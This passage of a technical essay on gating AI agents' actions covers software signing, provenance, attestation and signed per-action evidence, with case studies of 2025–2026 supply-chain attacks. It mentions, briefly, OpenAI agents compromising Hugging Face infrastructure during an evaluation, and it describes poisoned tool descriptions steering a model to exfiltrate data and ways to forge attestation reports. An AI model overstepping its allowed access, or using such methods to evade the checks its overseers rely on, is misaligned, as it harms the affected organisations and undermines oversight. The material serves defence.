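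The rule should name the branch and workflow as well as the repository, because a large repository can have dozens of workflows, and some may run code from strangers. A rule this specific needs an owner, because renaming a workflow will break every release until someone updates the rule. The agents whose releases it governs must not be able to edit it.

Rechecking everything at each of 10,000 requests a day would also be slow. SLSA allows a trusted verifier to examine all the records once and sign a short summary of its verdict, which the gate checks instead. The summary should have an expiry date, because a component that looked fine may turn out to be malicious a few days later.

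### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, with their versions and ideally their hashes. The two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The list is only modest evidence for a gate, because a malicious component can appear on it under its correct name and version. It is more useful once a particular version of a library is known to be malicious. A company with up-to-date lists can then find every affected program with one search, and the gate can refuse further releases of those programs.

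Lists of this kind can miss compromised build tools. NopalCyber recounts how the automated build of LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs reach AI models, installed a poisoned copy of Trivy. Trivy scanned the code during the build but never became part of the product, so a bill of materials for LiteLLM's finished package would normally not have included it. To catch such cases, a company also needs a list of its build tools.

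### What an agent depends on that may go unsigned

An agent's program and model can both have valid signatures while something else determines what the agent does. The main candidates are these:

| Dependency | What a malicious change could do | What the gate or its operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and instruction files | Give the agent different aims or remove its limits | Hash against the reviewed version |
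| Settings | Switch off approvals, or run a command whenever the agent starts | Hash, with no write access for the agent |
| Tool descriptions | Steer the model, which reads them as guidance, into sending data elsewhere | Hash at approval, and quarantine the tool when the text changes |
| Skills (folders of instructions and scripts for a task) | Combine misleading instructions with harmful code | One signed manifest for the whole folder |
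| Tool servers that the company runs | Return false results or misuse the agent's credentials | Signature, provenance record and fixed version |
| Tool servers that others run | The same, without any visible change | The server's certificate only, so limit what it can reach |
| Models that a provider hosts | Behave differently after an update | The model's version name, since the company cannot hash the weights |
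| Extensions and packages | Run code with the user's rights | Hashes that the company fixed in advance |

The security company Snyk reports that an early version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals credentials and uses them to spread through software packages, kept itself running through the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A check of Claude Code's signature would have passed, because the attackers didn't need to alter the program.

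The company can treat most of these items as one artifact by listing the prompt, settings, tool descriptions and skills in a single manifest. It signs the manifest after review, and the gate compares hashes each time an agent starts. People edit prompts far more often than they replace programs, so this process slows them down, and a team that has to wait a day for a signature will look for ways around the check. A quick automatic review for wording changes and a slower one for changes to settings or scripts would probably limit the delays and workarounds.

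Remote tool servers are harder to check because their operator can replace the code without changing the description, and the certificate still correctly identifies the operator. An agent's memory and the documents it retrieves change all the time, so signing them doesn't help much either. The rule against acting automatically on retrieved content is better protection for both.

### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

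The following table compares the documented attacks with the checks. The verdicts are mostly inferences from how each attack worked, because victims rarely report which checks they ran.

| Attack | Would have passed | Would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake "Solidity Language" extension, 2025 | A check for any valid signature | The expected signer |
| SleepyDuck extension, 2025 | The same publisher as the previous version | The genuine author as expected signer, or a review of the update |
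| Trivy, March 2026 | The official repository and version label | A hash fixed before the attack |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | The official package name | A hash fixed before the attack; perhaps a required provenance record |
| TanStack packages, May 2026 | Signature, source, builder and signer | A requirement for Build L3, or a hash fixed before the attack |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | Publisher name and extension identifier | Anthropic's own signature or hash, from a source other than Cursor's cache |

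A fixed hash appears so often because it blocks everything new, malicious or not. It protects a company only until the next update, when someone has to choose a new hash and rely on the other checks.

#### Borrowed names

In 2025 a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for Solidity, a programming language, in the AI code editor Cursor. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the fake copied the genuine extension's description and logo and ranked fourth in search results, while the genuine one ranked eighth. After the fake was removed, another copy appeared that replaced the lowercase "l" in the name of the genuine author, Juan Blanco, with a capital "I", which looks identical in Cursor's font. Software that compares identities character by character can detect the substitution.

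SleepyDuck shows a limit of that comparison. The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) describes an extension that appeared as a harmless library on 31 October 2025 and whose publisher added malware in an update the next day. The publisher's name was "juan-bianco", so a company that expected Blanco would have refused it. But many systems treat whoever signed the first version they see as the expected signer, and those would have accepted the update.

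The security firm Koi found that Cursor and similar editors recommended extensions that did not exist on Open VSX, so anyone could have registered the missing names. Koi registered some of them itself with harmless placeholders, and one got at least 500 installs, according to The Hacker News' *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions, Creating Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

#### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

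On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace delivered a malicious version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension under its genuine identifier for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) explains that the attacker had put new code before the extension's ordinary contents, so it ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. The code tried to set up persistent remote login access and sent the attacker the names of environment variables that looked like passwords or keys.

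*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) summarises Cursor's later investigation. The attacker began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a supplier. The key gave read-only access to a shared store, but the records there contained other credentials that gave access to some of Cursor's internal services. The attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place the altered extension directly on the cache that feeds the marketplace. The attack did not involve Anthropic's release process.

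Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that checking the publisher's name is useless when the publisher is real, and that defenders should watch what extensions do. He is right about names, but an attacker who controls Cursor's cache still can't sign as Anthropic. If the editor had required Anthropic's signature over the exact file, the altered version should have failed the check. If it had relied on a hash stored in the same cache, the attacker could have replaced both the file and the hash. Rojas mentions no signature check in Cursor's account, so it is unclear whether the editor lacked one or the attacker got round it.

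Comparing sources might also have exposed the malicious version. Researchers first reported that it was on Open VSX, but Cursor later said that Open VSX was not compromised, and Microsoft said the same of its own marketplace. A company that had looked up the same version there would have found a different file or none.

#### Trivy and LiteLLM

Trivy scans software for known flaws and runs in thousands of automated builds. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP used a service account of Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, to replace the code behind 76 of 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub component, according to Hartman and Johnson (2026). A version label in Git, the code-sharing system, is a pointer that someone with enough rights can move to different code. Builds that fetched the component by a replaced label, even one they had used for months, received a program that steals credentials, while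 builds that fetched it by the hash of the old code should still have received the old code.

The group also published a malicious new release of Trivy itself. Kaspersky's *Trojanization of Trivy, Checkmarx, and LiteLLM solutions* notes that the malware reached the official build workflows and Docker images (ready-to-run packaged programs). A check that the software came from Aqua's own repository would therefore have passed. A signature check might have passed too, if the stolen credentials gave access to the usual signing process.

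LiteLLM's build then installed the poisoned Trivy release because it did not pin Trivy to a specific version, and two malicious versions of LiteLLM followed. A rule requiring a provenance record from LiteLLM's usual workflow would have stopped the attackers if they uploaded these versions from outside the build with a stolen token, but probably not if they worked from inside the build.

#### TanStack and valid provenance

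An attack on TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web programmers, shows that malicious packages can carry valid provenance records. On 11 May 2026 TeamPCP published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA reconstructs the attack in three stages:

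1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from such proposals with the privileges of the main repository.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache which the genuine release workflow would later use.
3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code found the build's identity token in memory. With that token it obtained Sigstore certificates and published the packages.

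The resulting provenance records correctly named the repository, builder, workflow and branch, so the rule about source, builder and signer would have admitted all the packages. The worm then spread further, to 373 malicious versions of 169 packages by Snyk's count. The monitoring company Grafana Labs was among the victims, though the outside investigators it hired found no evidence that anyone had altered the software it delivers to customers.

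Early reports, including one by Kurmi (2026) for StepSecurity, which detected the attack, said the packages had valid Build L3 records. The SLSA project says the signatures were genuine but the build platform met only L2, because L3 requires a platform to stop builds from poisoning each other's caches or reaching signing credentials. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the attack used exactly those two weaknesses, so the correction seems fair. A gate should therefore keep its own list of platforms that meet L3 rather than infer the level from a valid signature.

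The accounts also differ on how the publishing token was obtained, which affects the rule. Endor Labs says that the package registry trusted TanStack's whole repository, so a workflow run started from a stray commit could request a token. If so, trusting only one branch and workflow would have helped. In SLSA's version, the token came from the real release workflow on the main branch, so the narrower rule would have made no difference. SLSA's version is safer to plan for because it points to TanStack's own postmortem as the primary account. Narrowing the rule takes little work in either case.

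The attack did leave one visible sign, which was that both workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. A test had caught a problem, but the packages were already out. An alert for packages from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours. A gate at the invented company could go further and refuse any file whose build has not finished successfully.

### Does a signature make software safe?

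These attacks, like the SolarWinds backdoor before them, show that signed software can still be unsafe. The signer may be malicious, as in SleepyDuck. An attacker may control an honest signer's build, as at TanStack. Even an honest signer with an uncompromised build can ship a serious mistake.

There are two good replies to the stronger objection that signing has become pointless because capable attackers now target the build and have it sign their work.

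Signing reduces the number of people and systems that can mount an attack, because an attacker needs control of the signer's key, login or build to pass the signature check. Without that check, anyone who can alter the file on its way to the user could attack, including whoever runs or breaks into a cache, a mirror site or a network. Even L2 provenance stops dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers a package under a name that a company's build will fetch by mistake.

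If half of the invented company's harmful requests involve files that someone swapped after signing, and the check catches all of those, the chance that a request with a valid signature is harmful falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000. That reduction is worth having, but the other half of the harmful requests still have valid signatures. The share of harmful requests that involve swapped files will also change as attackers adapt, because a check that reliably stops swapped files gives them a reason to attack the build instead.

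The other reply is that signing speeds up recall. After a compromise, the company has to find out which files are bad and where they ran. Hashes identify the files exactly, even when a good and a bad copy share a name and version number. The public log helps the publisher list everything signed in its name during the attack, so the gate can refuse those files and keep accepting earlier releases. Recall is much harder if a long-lived key is stolen and there are no trustworthy timestamps, because the thief can backdate signatures and the company may have to reject every file the key ever signed.

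Recalling software doesn't undo what it has already done. In the Cursor case, uninstalling the extension left the backdoor in place, and Cursor advised users to isolate affected machines and replace any credentials those machines could reach. Recording which hashes each agent has loaded makes it possible to tell whose credentials to replace first.

Independent rebuilding is one of the few measures that would have dealt with the TanStack attack directly. Another party builds the same source on its own machines and compares the result with the original. A poisoned cache in the original build doesn't affect the second one, so the files differ. The method requires builds that give identical output each time, which many projects haven't achieved, and it doesn't help if the source code itself is malicious.

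### Waiting before using a new release

Waiting takes less work. The company quarantines every new outside release for, say, three days and admits it only if nobody has reported a problem. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, also recommends a short review window for newly published packages. Three days would have been more than enough for the malicious Claude Code extension, which was gone within half a day.

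The waiting period should start when the company first sees a particular hash, not when the version was published. In the Trivy attack, the version labels were old and only the code behind them was new, so a rule based on the version's age would have let the malware in. The same could happen if an attacker replaces a file in a cache without changing its published date.

Waiting to install a new release can still help when everyone waits, because scanners can examine the release without depending on victims to reveal malware. StepSecurity says that an automated analyser detected the TanStack packages, and a security firm, Phorion, found the altered Claude Code extension. Scanners can miss malware, though, and SleepyDuck included code to evade the isolated environments that analysts use. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months, longer than any practical waiting period.

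Delay is expensive when the release fixes a security flaw. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was, and the company stays exposed while the fix sits in quarantine. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × M > d × c

where p is the chance that the release is malicious and that someone exposes it during the wait, M is the loss from installing it, d is the number of days and c is the cost of each day without the release.

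Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and M is $10 million, so that waiting avoids an expected loss of $1,000. Delaying an ordinary update that saves the company $100 a day costs $300 over three days, so the company should wait. But if the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, and each day of exposure carries a 0.5% chance of a $2 million break-in, the expected cost of delay is $10,000 a day, or $30,000 over three days. The company should install that fix without waiting, even if malicious releases are ten times more common than it thinks.

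Thoughtworks therefore advises keeping a fast lane for urgent, verified security patches. As with the emergency rule, an attacker may label a malicious release urgent, so the company needs evidence beyond the release notes. It can require a public warning about the flaw from an independent source, confirm that it runs the affected component, and check the signature and provenance record as usual. If the company can switch off the vulnerable feature in the meantime, c falls sharply and the fix can wait with the other updates.

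## Attesting the machine and software an agent runs on

The company can check every file and still not know what its machines are running. Someone who controls a server could start a deployment agent with altered software, or copy the agent's credentials and use them from another computer. In remote attestation, the machine's hardware signs a report on the software the machine started, and a separate service checks the report before the gate relies on it.

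### Who does what

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 description of remote attestation, name three main roles:

- The attester, here the machine that the agent runs on, produces evidence about its own state.
- The verifier checks the evidence and compares it with reference values, such as the hashes of approved software.
- The relying party, here the gate, decides what to do with the verifier's result.

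The verifier relies on information from two other parties. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware's ability to sign evidence securely. A reference value provider supplies the expected hashes. For firmware (the low-level software that starts the machine), this provider is usually the manufacturer again, while for the agent's software it would be the company's own build service. The gate needs the verifier's public key, and the people who configure it need to know clearly what the verifier checks. The gate doesn't have to parse each chip maker's report format.

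The verifier's result can reach the gate in two ways. In the passport model, the machine gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to the gate, and it can reuse that result for later requests. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the gate, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. Passports keep working for a while if the verifier goes down, but they can go out of date. Background checks are current but need the verifier for every request.

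At the invented company, the two methods put a similar load on the verifier. If each of its 50 machines renews its passport every ten minutes, the verifier performs 7,200 checks a day, compared with 10,000 if it checks every request. The company could use passports for most releases and a background check for anything that grants access rights.

### One exchange, step by step

With the passport model, a release of build 4812 might go as follows:

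1. The verifier sends the agent's machine a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
2. The machine's security hardware retrieves its measurements, which are hashes of the firmware and software that the machine started.
3. The agent's software creates a key pair and gives the hardware the nonce and a hash of the public key.
4. The hardware puts all of this into a report and signs it with a private key that should never leave the hardware.
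5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements and firmware version with its reference values.
6. If everything matches, the verifier signs a result that names the agent's public key and expires after ten minutes.
7. The company's token service checks the result and issues an access token that works only with the agent's private key.
8. The agent sends the release request with the token, and the gate evaluates it together with the other signals.

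The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The key in step 3 prevents relaying, in which an attacker on a compromised machine forwards the challenge to a clean machine and passes on its genuine report. The token would then work only with the clean machine's key, which the attacker doesn't have. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, describes a 64-byte field in the report that software can fill for these purposes. The field exactly fits a 32-byte nonce and a SHA-256 hash of the key.

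A verifier can also judge freshness by timestamps, but many protected environments lack a trusted clock of their own. Alternatively, a central service can send all parties a new number every few minutes, so the verifier does not have to store a separate nonce for each machine.

All three methods show only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the values in a report may be much older than the signature. For example, a machine that started three weeks ago can sign a three-week-old measurement today. The company can limit the gap by restarting its agents from a clean image every day.

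### What the hardware can measure

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, usually by encrypting its memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine this way, so even the cloud provider's hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, cannot read the protected memory.

AMD's security processor measures such a virtual machine while loading it. Memory comes in small blocks called pages, and each page updates a running hash d:

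d(n) = SHA-384(d(n−1), SHA-384(page n), address, type, permissions)

Each value includes the previous one, so changing a single byte, loading a page at another address or changing the order gives a different final hash. According to Asad and colleagues, the measurement typically covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, its first files and its start-up settings. It doesn't cover disks that the system opens later, code that it downloads or anything that changes while it runs. Much of what determines an agent's behaviour falls outside it:

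| Part of the agent | Covered by the launch measurement? | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and start-up settings | Yes | Compare with the reference value |
| Agent program and local model | Usually not, since they load from disk | Put the disk image's hash in the start-up settings, so that the kernel rejects a changed disk |
| Prompt, tool descriptions and skills | Usually not | Have measured software hash the signed manifest and add the result to the report |
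| Web pages, messages and memory | No | Nothing to compare them with |
| A model that a provider hosts | No | Only the provider could attest it |

The second and third rows form a chain in which each layer checks the next before starting it. If the kernel doesn't enforce the disk hash, the measurement can be correct even if the agent program is fake.

A company that hosts its own model also needs evidence about the graphics processors that do most of the calculations. Recent ones, such as NVIDIA's H100, can sign reports on their firmware and settings, but those reports don't identify the model's weights, so the software that loads the weights has to hash them. The verifier also has to confirm that the reports from the main processor and the graphics processor belong to the same running system. Otherwise an attacker could combine a genuine graphics processor report with a report from another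 machine.

### How the claims travel

*RFC 9711* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues), a proposed internet standard since April 2025, defines a common format for all this, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT). An EAT is a list of named claims with a signature or similar protection. The simplest example in the RFC contains a nonce, a device number, the manufacturer's number, and the name and version of the software. The nonce must contain at least 64 bits of randomness, so the chance of guessing it is at most about 1 in 18 billion billion.

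The same format can carry evidence from the machine to the verifier and results from the verifier to the gate. A result might reduce fifty measurements to "pass", or forward some of them unchanged. The gate's operator has to know which checks a "pass" requires, because the standard leaves that choice to the verifier's policy.

The standard also makes every claim optional, and by default software ignores any claim it doesn't understand. A token can therefore be valid without containing any claim about the kernel, so the gate needs its own list of required claims. Lundblade and colleagues mention that a result can lead to partial trust, such as allowing payments only up to a limit, which corresponds to allowing an action with narrower rights.

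Messous (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposed standard claims for the integrity of a model's parameters, the origin of its training data and the limits on what data it may access. That individual draft had an expiry date of 27 August 2026. A chip can hash the weights it loads, but it cannot measure where the training data came from, so that claim depends on someone else's assertion.

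### Releasing a key only after a pass

The company can also withhold something the machine needs until the machine passes attestation. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer puts an encrypted AI model on its customers' devices, and its server releases the decryption key only to a device whose protected environment passes attestation. The server can encrypt that key with the public key in the verifier's result, so that only the attested software can decrypt it.

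The same method works for credentials. A server that fails attestation never receives the production password, so it has no password to bypass the gate with. Only the enforcement point should receive the credential, not the agent, even if the agent's machine passes attestation. The company therefore has to attest the enforcement point's machine too.

Once a machine has a key, nobody can guarantee that it deletes it. If the key decrypts a model, a failed attestation check later on is too late to protect the weights. Credentials are easier to withdraw, because the company can issue ones that expire after a few minutes and decline to renew them.

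### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) combines this evidence with several other kinds in one signed record for AI agents. OPAQUE, a confidential computing vendor, developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Several of these developers sell products that a TRACE record depends on. OPAQUE contributed the specification to the Linux Foundation (2026), which announced in August that it would take over its governance.

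The record is an EAT. The example on PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, a page in the public registry of Python packages, has these main parts:

| Part | Content | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, version and hash of the weights | The user of a hosted model cannot compute the hash |
| Runtime | Type of hardware and launch measurement | Omits changes after launch |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether they are enforced | Bad rules have a valid hash too |
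| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Somebody has to choose the right label |
| Tool transcript | Hash of the log and number of calls | Omits calls that bypass the logging software |
| Build provenance | Builder, hash and SLSA level | The example has level 2, which still requires trust in everyone who can influence the build |
| Appraisal | The verifier's verdict and policy | Depends on what that policy covers |

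The record also contains the agent's identity, a public key and a link to a public log. One signature covers the whole record, so an attacker can't combine one agent's policy with another's transcript. The gate can use the runtime and policy parts before an action. The transcript describes calls the agent has already made, so it is mainly useful for audits.

A TRACE record can show that a log hasn't changed since the software signed it, but an agent that used a stolen password to reach the database by another route would leave no entry in that log. Aaron Fulkerson, OPAQUE's chief executive, therefore overstates what TRACE can prove when he claims in Infosecurity Magazine that with it "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did".

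TRACE is also young. PyPI lists version 0.1 as a developer preview that may change incompatibly before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks, or about 1,900 a day, but download counts don't show how many organisations use TRACE or whether any gate has ever refused an action because of it. Automated builds often download the same package again on every run, and seven builds doing so every five minutes would produce about 2,000 downloads a day.

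It is also unclear who will host the technical work. The Linux Foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI, but the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements, according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine.

### Correct software, harmful actions

A passing result identifies the software and settings that a machine started with. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", and a program with a backdoor still has a valid hash. The procurement agent that placed forty bad orders would have passed, because its software was unaltered. An intruder who exploits a bug in the running program doesn't change the launch measurement either.

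OPAQUE promotes TRACE partly by citing a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OPAQUE is right that a written policy doesn't prove which controls were in force, and attestation could have supplied better records of them. But attestation alone probably wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the agents were presumably running the software OpenAI intended.

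Some people use "attestation" more loosely. In AEGIS, it refers to behaviour checks, and others use it for signed statements about outside facts, such as that an invoice exists. Neither identifies the software on a machine.

Attestation can still help against manipulated agents by protecting the other checks. Labelling each instruction with its origin works only if nobody has altered the software that applies the labels, a weakness Darapaneni and colleagues conceded. The company can run that software in its own attested environment, separate from the agent. The gate can then confirm that the reviewed version started, but the labels are reliable only if that version has no exploitable bugs.

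### Keeping reference values current

Every update to the measured software changes its hash, so a verifier that still has the old reference values will reject updated machines. Suppose half the invented company's machines have a new image and the verifier has reference values only for the old one. The gate would then refuse about 208 legitimate requests an hour, twice as many as a 1% false denial rate produces in a day.

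To avoid this, the build service can compute the expected measurement for each new image and send it to the verifier before any machine gets the image. This works on AMD's processors because the measurement leaves out the random keys that differ at each launch. The verifier should accept both the old and new measurements during the changeover and drop the old one on a fixed date, because outdated images, like outdated signed files, would otherwise still pass.

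Verifiers usually need to check firmware against a minimum version instead of an exact hash. For one flaw in AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the fixed firmware and the minimum value that attestation should then require for the SEV-SNP component, 0x1D (29). That value doesn't apply to other processor families, some of which arrange the version fields differently. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* shows that a working group is preparing a common format for sending reference values and endorsements to verifiers, but someone still has to publish the correct values on time.

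### Attacks on the hardware since 2025

A company that relies on attestation has to trust the chip maker instead of the cloud provider's hypervisor and administrators. The chip maker designs the circuits, writes the security processor's firmware and protects the root keys. If any of these fail, false reports can carry valid signatures. The company also has to trust anyone who can physically reach the machine, as several attacks published in 2025 show.

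The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks used a small device attached to a server's memory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended the method to DDR5, the newer type of memory, with TEE.fail. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), but the equipment is cheap and the attack takes about three minutes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the encrypted traffic still reveals information.

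TEE.fail recovered cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. According to The Hacker News (2025), these sometimes included the keys that sign attestation reports, taken from fully updated machines. The researchers also showed that an attacker with such keys can run AI workloads without the protection of NVIDIA's graphics processors while making them appear protected.

An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key and forge reports showing that it runs the victim's approved software. A verifier that accepts reports from any genuine chip would accept the forged ones too, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's data centre.

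Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. In its *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same view in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no mitigations. This is consistent with the products' design, which protects against hostile software. It is less reassuring for customers who chose the products because they don't trust their host, since the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building that houses the machine.

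Makers sometimes respond to attacks they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different physical attack that might have let an attacker run code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also assigns the fix a bit in the attestation report, so verifiers can require it.

#### Forged reports without physical access

Some attacks need only software. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found that an attacker with full control of a host's software can extract the root secret of AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, known as Milan, and use it to forge a valid report for any firmware version. They told AMD about the two parts of the attack in January and April 2026. AMD replied that no action was needed, because the second part depends on the first and the first exploits a flaw that was already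 public. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first part as a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and that current firmware prevents.

The reply doesn't solve the verifier's problem, because someone who controls the host may be able to reinstall the old firmware, take the secret, and then issue reports that list the newest version. Those reports would pass a rule that requires a minimum version. The finding applies only to Milan, and later generations aren't known to have the same weakness, so a cautious company could stop accepting Milan machines it doesn't control.

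#### Proving who manages a machine

Physical attacks require access to a machine, so it helps to know whose building it is in. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that owners could vouch for their own devices, and Sakurai has built a tool for doing so. An organisation reads the unique number of each of its processors from data signed by the chip maker, and issues a certificate for it. The verifier accepts an attestation report only if the number in it matches a certificate from an organisation it trusts. The extra check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware.

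If an attacker steals a key from their own server, the forged reports fail the check because they carry that server's number. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. Intel offers a similar system for its own processors, and AMD offers keys that tie a report to a particular cloud provider. None of these measures helps if the attacker works in the trusted data centre, or if the organisation sells an old server and forgets to revoke its certificate.

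Sakurai doesn't expect a hardware fix soon, because it would mean redesigning the processors' memory encryption. Until then, a company that rents protected machines from a large cloud provider relies on the provider's locks and staff as well as the chips. That is probably fine for most deployments, but machines in shared offices or from unknown hosts deserve much less trust.

### What the gate should do when attestation fails

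#### A mismatch

If a measurement doesn't match, the gate should deny consequential actions from that machine and the token service should stop issuing credentials to it. Someone should then check whether the measurement belongs to an approved build. If it does, the reference values are probably out of date, and adding the measurement to them solves the problem. If nobody can account for the measurement, the company should quarantine the machine, preserve it for investigation and revoke every credential issued to it since it last passed. The agent's work can move to another machine, because a mismatch is evidence about the machine, not the agent's model or instructions.

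#### A stale result

An expired result isn't evidence of tampering, so the gate should hold the request and ask the machine for a new report with a new nonce. If the machine responds and passes, the request proceeds. If the verifier is down, the outage rule for that action applies. If the machine doesn't respond, it may have been compromised, but a cloud provider can also pause a protected virtual machine at any time, and the hardware doesn't guarantee that it will keep running. The gate should keep holding the machine's requests and alert an engineer after a few failed attempts.

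How long an attestation result stays valid should depend on the action. At the invented company, an average machine makes only one or two gated requests in ten minutes, so reusing a result for that long saves little work. An attacker who takes over a machine just after it passes could make many more requests before the result expires. A request to grant access rights should therefore always require a new result.

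#### A newly disclosed flaw

When a researcher or chip maker discloses a flaw, existing reports keep passing until somebody changes the rules. The company first has to find the affected machines, which is easy if it has kept the processor models and firmware versions from earlier reports. What it does next depends on what the flaw allows:

| What the flaw allows | If a firmware update fixes it | If nothing fixes it |
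|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing protected memory | Move consequential actions to other machines, update, then raise the minimum version | Keep using the machines only where the company trusts everyone who could carry out the attack |
| Forging reports | As above, but first check that the old keys can't sign for the new version | Treat a pass as missing evidence unless the company has other proof of who controls the machine |

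AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes an example for the upper left cell, a flaw in some of AMD's newer processors that an attacker with administrator rights could use to tamper with a protected virtual machine. Customers usually have to wait for the server's manufacturer to pass on the update that fixes such a flaw, so the company can't always raise the minimum version on the day the flaw is announced. If it raised the minimum before the update reached its machines, the gate would refuse all of their requests, including any urgent patches.

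Updating the firmware doesn't protect secrets that have already leaked. If an attacker could have exploited the flaw on a machine, the company should replace the credentials it released to that machine, and send the new ones only after the machine passes attestation under the stricter rules.

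## Tying the evidence to one requested action

An unaltered deployment agent on an attested machine can hold a correctly signed file and still make a request that the gate should refuse. The evidence describes the agent, the machine or the file, but the gate has to decide about one request at one moment. Suppose the tests passed for build 4811, and the agent presents that result with a request to release build 4812. The result is genuine and validly signed, but it isn't evidence about build 4812. Security engineers call this reuse replay. Evidence can also go out of date, as when an engineer approves a release at nine, a manager freezes releases at ten, and the agent acts on the approval at eleven.

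*Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent's identity and authority don't prove that a specific request satisfies the policy in its context.

### Signed statements for a declared intent

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) models its solution on how institutions control powerful people. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration. This evidence must come from parties other than the doctor, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning.

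In his design, the agent plans as it likes but has no power to execute the actions on a designated list. To get one of them done, it has to collect evidence:

1. The agent declares its intent, for instance to release a program to production.
2. The gate issues a random identifier for that intent and returns a list of the evidence it requires.
3. The agent takes the identifier to independent sources, such as the test service. Each source checks one condition and signs a statement of what it found.
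4. The agent submits the statements to the gate, which verifies them and applies a fixed rule.
5. If the rule allows the action, the gate executes it or issues a signed token that permits only that action. It logs the decision either way.

Each source signs a statement containing its own name, the intent identifier, an expiry time and the facts. The agent carries the statements but can't change or invent them, because it doesn't have the sources' private keys. Salfeld-Nebgen calls the statements attestations, in the looser sense of the word.

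Before it applies the rule, the gate makes four checks, and a failure in any of them ends the request:

- The signature on each statement matches the public key that the source registered in advance.
- The identifier in each statement matches the declared intent.
- No statement has expired.
- No required statement is missing.

The gate then combines the verified facts and applies the rule to them. Because the rule is fixed, the same facts always produce the same decision, and an outsider can repeat the evaluation later from the stored statements.

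#### Releasing build 4812

Salfeld-Nebgen's own example is a software release. It requires statements from a test service, a code review system and a security scanner. Coverage is the share of the program's code that the tests run. The test results below are his, and the other results are invented:

| Source | Signed facts | Condition in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test service | All tests passed, coverage 94.2% | Tests passed and coverage at least 80% |
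| Code review | Two approvals, no unresolved comments | At least two approvals and no unresolved comments |
| Security scan | No critical or high-severity vulnerabilities, three medium ones | No critical or high-severity vulnerabilities |

The gate allows this release. It would deny the release if coverage were 79%, however good the other results were, because every condition has to hold. If the scan statement had expired a minute earlier, the request would fail before the gate evaluated the rule. It would also fail at that stage if the agent reused the review statement from yesterday's release, because that statement contains yesterday's identifier.

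A completed action produces a signed receipt, which can serve as evidence for a later action. The invented company could enforce its trial on 1% of servers by requiring the trial's receipt before a release to all of them. The receipt would show only that the trial took place, so the rule should also require a statement from the monitoring system that the trial went well.

#### What the printed example leaves open

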